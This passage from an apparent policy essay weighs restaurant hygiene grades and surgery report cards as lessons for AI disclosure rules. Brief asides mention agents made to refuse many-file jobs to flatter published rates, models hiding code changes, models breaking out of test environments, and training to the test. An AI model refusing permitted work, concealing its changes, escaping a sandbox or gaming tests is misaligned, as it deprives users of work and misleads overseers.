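| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

They also ran a placebo test, applying the original statistical model to the other southern counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, which none had. The model estimated a fall of roughly 24% in food-related admissions there, compared with about 27% for Los Angeles. Northern California had escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

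The model had another flaw. Across California, food-related admissions were falling while other digestive admissions rose. The model allowed the two trends to differ inside Los Angeles but not outside it, so its estimate of the grades' effect included part of a statewide change. Once Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the southern counties for comparison, the effect disappeared.

Jin and Leslie (2019) published a reply under the same title. They found that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but not relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the county's grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began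 in 1994. If the benefits of grading had spread, Los Angeles should have improved first and most, but the estimated effect was equal everywhere in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors had not yet reached most restaurants. The main source of the outbreak appeared to be a single large egg ranch, and the egg industry responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules.

The outbreak is the more convincing explanation, but it doesn't show that grades have no effect on health. In a working-paper version, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader say that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions.

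Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand. Diners responded to the grades, which gave restaurants a financial reason to earn better ones. It is now less certain how much cleaner the kitchens became, because the hospital data had been Jin and Leslie's most direct evidence against the suspicion that inspectors were being lenient. Transparency Policy reports that Ho's research on other cities found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

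### Report cards that changed who got surgery

A seller can also improve a published measure by choosing easier cases. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly patients to compare those two states with others. They found that patients and hospitals became better matched, but providers shifted surgery towards healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker patients worsened. Ho and colleagues list this study among those with discouraging results because it concluded that publishing the death rates had reduced social welfare.

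Suppose, for example, that a hospital operates on 80 patients with a 2% risk of death and 20 sicker patients with a 10% risk. It expects 3.6 deaths, a rate of 3.6%. If it turns away the sicker patients, its expected death rate falls to 2%, although its surgeons are no better. But if those 20 patients have a 20% risk of death without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 patients rises from 3.6 to 5.6. States adjust the published rates for how ill the patients are, but a surgeon can see warning signs that the adjustment misses.

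AI companies could select tasks in a similar way. If a law required them to publish how often their agents wrongly delete files, a company could make its agent refuse any job that involves many files. The published rate would improve, but users with those jobs would have to do them by hand or use a worse tool. OpenAI faced a related trade-off between persistence and staying within scope in GPT-6.1 Astra. Publishing refusals and unfinished tasks alongside failures would make this selection easier to see.

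Results from other fields are mixed. Ho and colleagues cite research in which report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but only minimally. In another study, grades given to schools affected house prices in the short term, but the effect faded as people saw how much the grades varied by chance. Jin and Leslie mention a study in which free referral services told parents about the quality and prices of child care, but the quality of care did not change in response.

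### Simple information, active users and attentive companies

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, tries to explain why some disclosure rules work and others fail. For a rule to work, they argue, people need simple, comparable information and must act on it, and companies must notice and respond. Restaurant grading was their model case, though Ho and colleagues point out that the book relied only on the Los Angeles evidence for it. The illness result no longer supports their argument, but the revenue result still does, because it concerns what diners did and what restaurants stood to gain.

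A hygiene grade is simple because the county set the scoring rules beforehand. Inspectors started at 100 and took off fixed amounts, such as 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. Diners could compare two restaurants by looking at the grades in their windows. System cards are long, and they are hard to compare because each developer chooses most of its own tests.

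A government could condense the results into a letter grade for each model, but scores might then cluster at the lowest A, as in the spike at 90. Developers would have little reason to improve a model beyond that score, and an evaluator who depended on a company's goodwill might be tempted to round up. Publishing the underlying score as well would reduce both problems.

Users of AI can act on information if they get it in time. A business that uses several models can move work between them within days. It is less clear that a safety result would lead users to switch. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant protects himself, but Hugging Face could not have protected itself from the models that attacked it by buying a different one. In such cases, pressure has to come from courts, regulators or the press.

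Frontier developers notice what people publish about them, because there are only a few of them and reporters and investors follow each launch. It is harder to work out how much business the criticism costs them. Restaurants in Los Angeles could compare their takings before and after a new hygiene grade card appeared in the window, but Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 had too many possible causes for anyone to tell how much one disclosed fault mattered.

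For disclosure to improve a product, the company must also know how to fix the problem. A restaurant that loses inspection points for storing food too warm can repair its refrigerator. A developer whose model hides changes to code may have no such clear fix, and a crude one can backfire, as it did when OpenAI trained a model against suspicious reasoning. Poor explainability therefore makes disclosure less effective, even when customers respond as they should in theory.

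### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Los Angeles County had about 20,000 restaurants, so a diner who disliked one restaurant's grade could easily find another with a better grade. Only about five companies train the most capable American models. If all their models have the same weakness, customers who learn about it through disclosure can't avoid it by switching.

The small number of large frontier developers also makes it difficult to learn whether a rule works. Cities in Los Angeles County started requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades at different times, and inspectors reached restaurants on different dates, so researchers had groups to compare. But California's law began to apply to every large frontier developer on the same day, and those companies sell the same models in states without such a law.

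Serious incidents are also too rare for a change in their number to be detected reliably. Suppose a disclosure law cut them from an average of five a year to four, a 20% reduction, which is the same size as the disputed effect on food poisoning. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 70 years of data from before the law and another 70 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Near misses and smaller faults are more common, so a reporting rule that covered them would produce useful evidence much sooner.

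Researchers in the other fields could at least agree on what to count, such as the days until a patch came out or the number of patients who survived. Honesty and explainability in AI have no equivalent measure. Officials could still require companies to publish the results of a common set of tests, but companies would then train their models to do well on those tests.

Published results about AI models also go out of date quickly. Inspectors in Los Angeles visited each restaurant about twice a year, and the kitchen was usually much the same when they came back. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by November. The two differed greatly in how often they broke out of a test environment, so a careful study of the June model would have misled anyone who used it to judge the November one.

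A rule could deal with part of this problem by covering a company's practices as well as its models, because practices are likely to change more slowly than products. These practices include how quickly a developer fixes reported faults, how often it overrides its testers and how many of its agents' actions it monitors. The software evidence suggests starting with the speed of repairs. An outside body could give developers a fixed time to deal with each fault it reports, then publish how long they took and whether the fix worked. It would need to retest each new version, because retraining a model can bring back a fault the company had already fixed.
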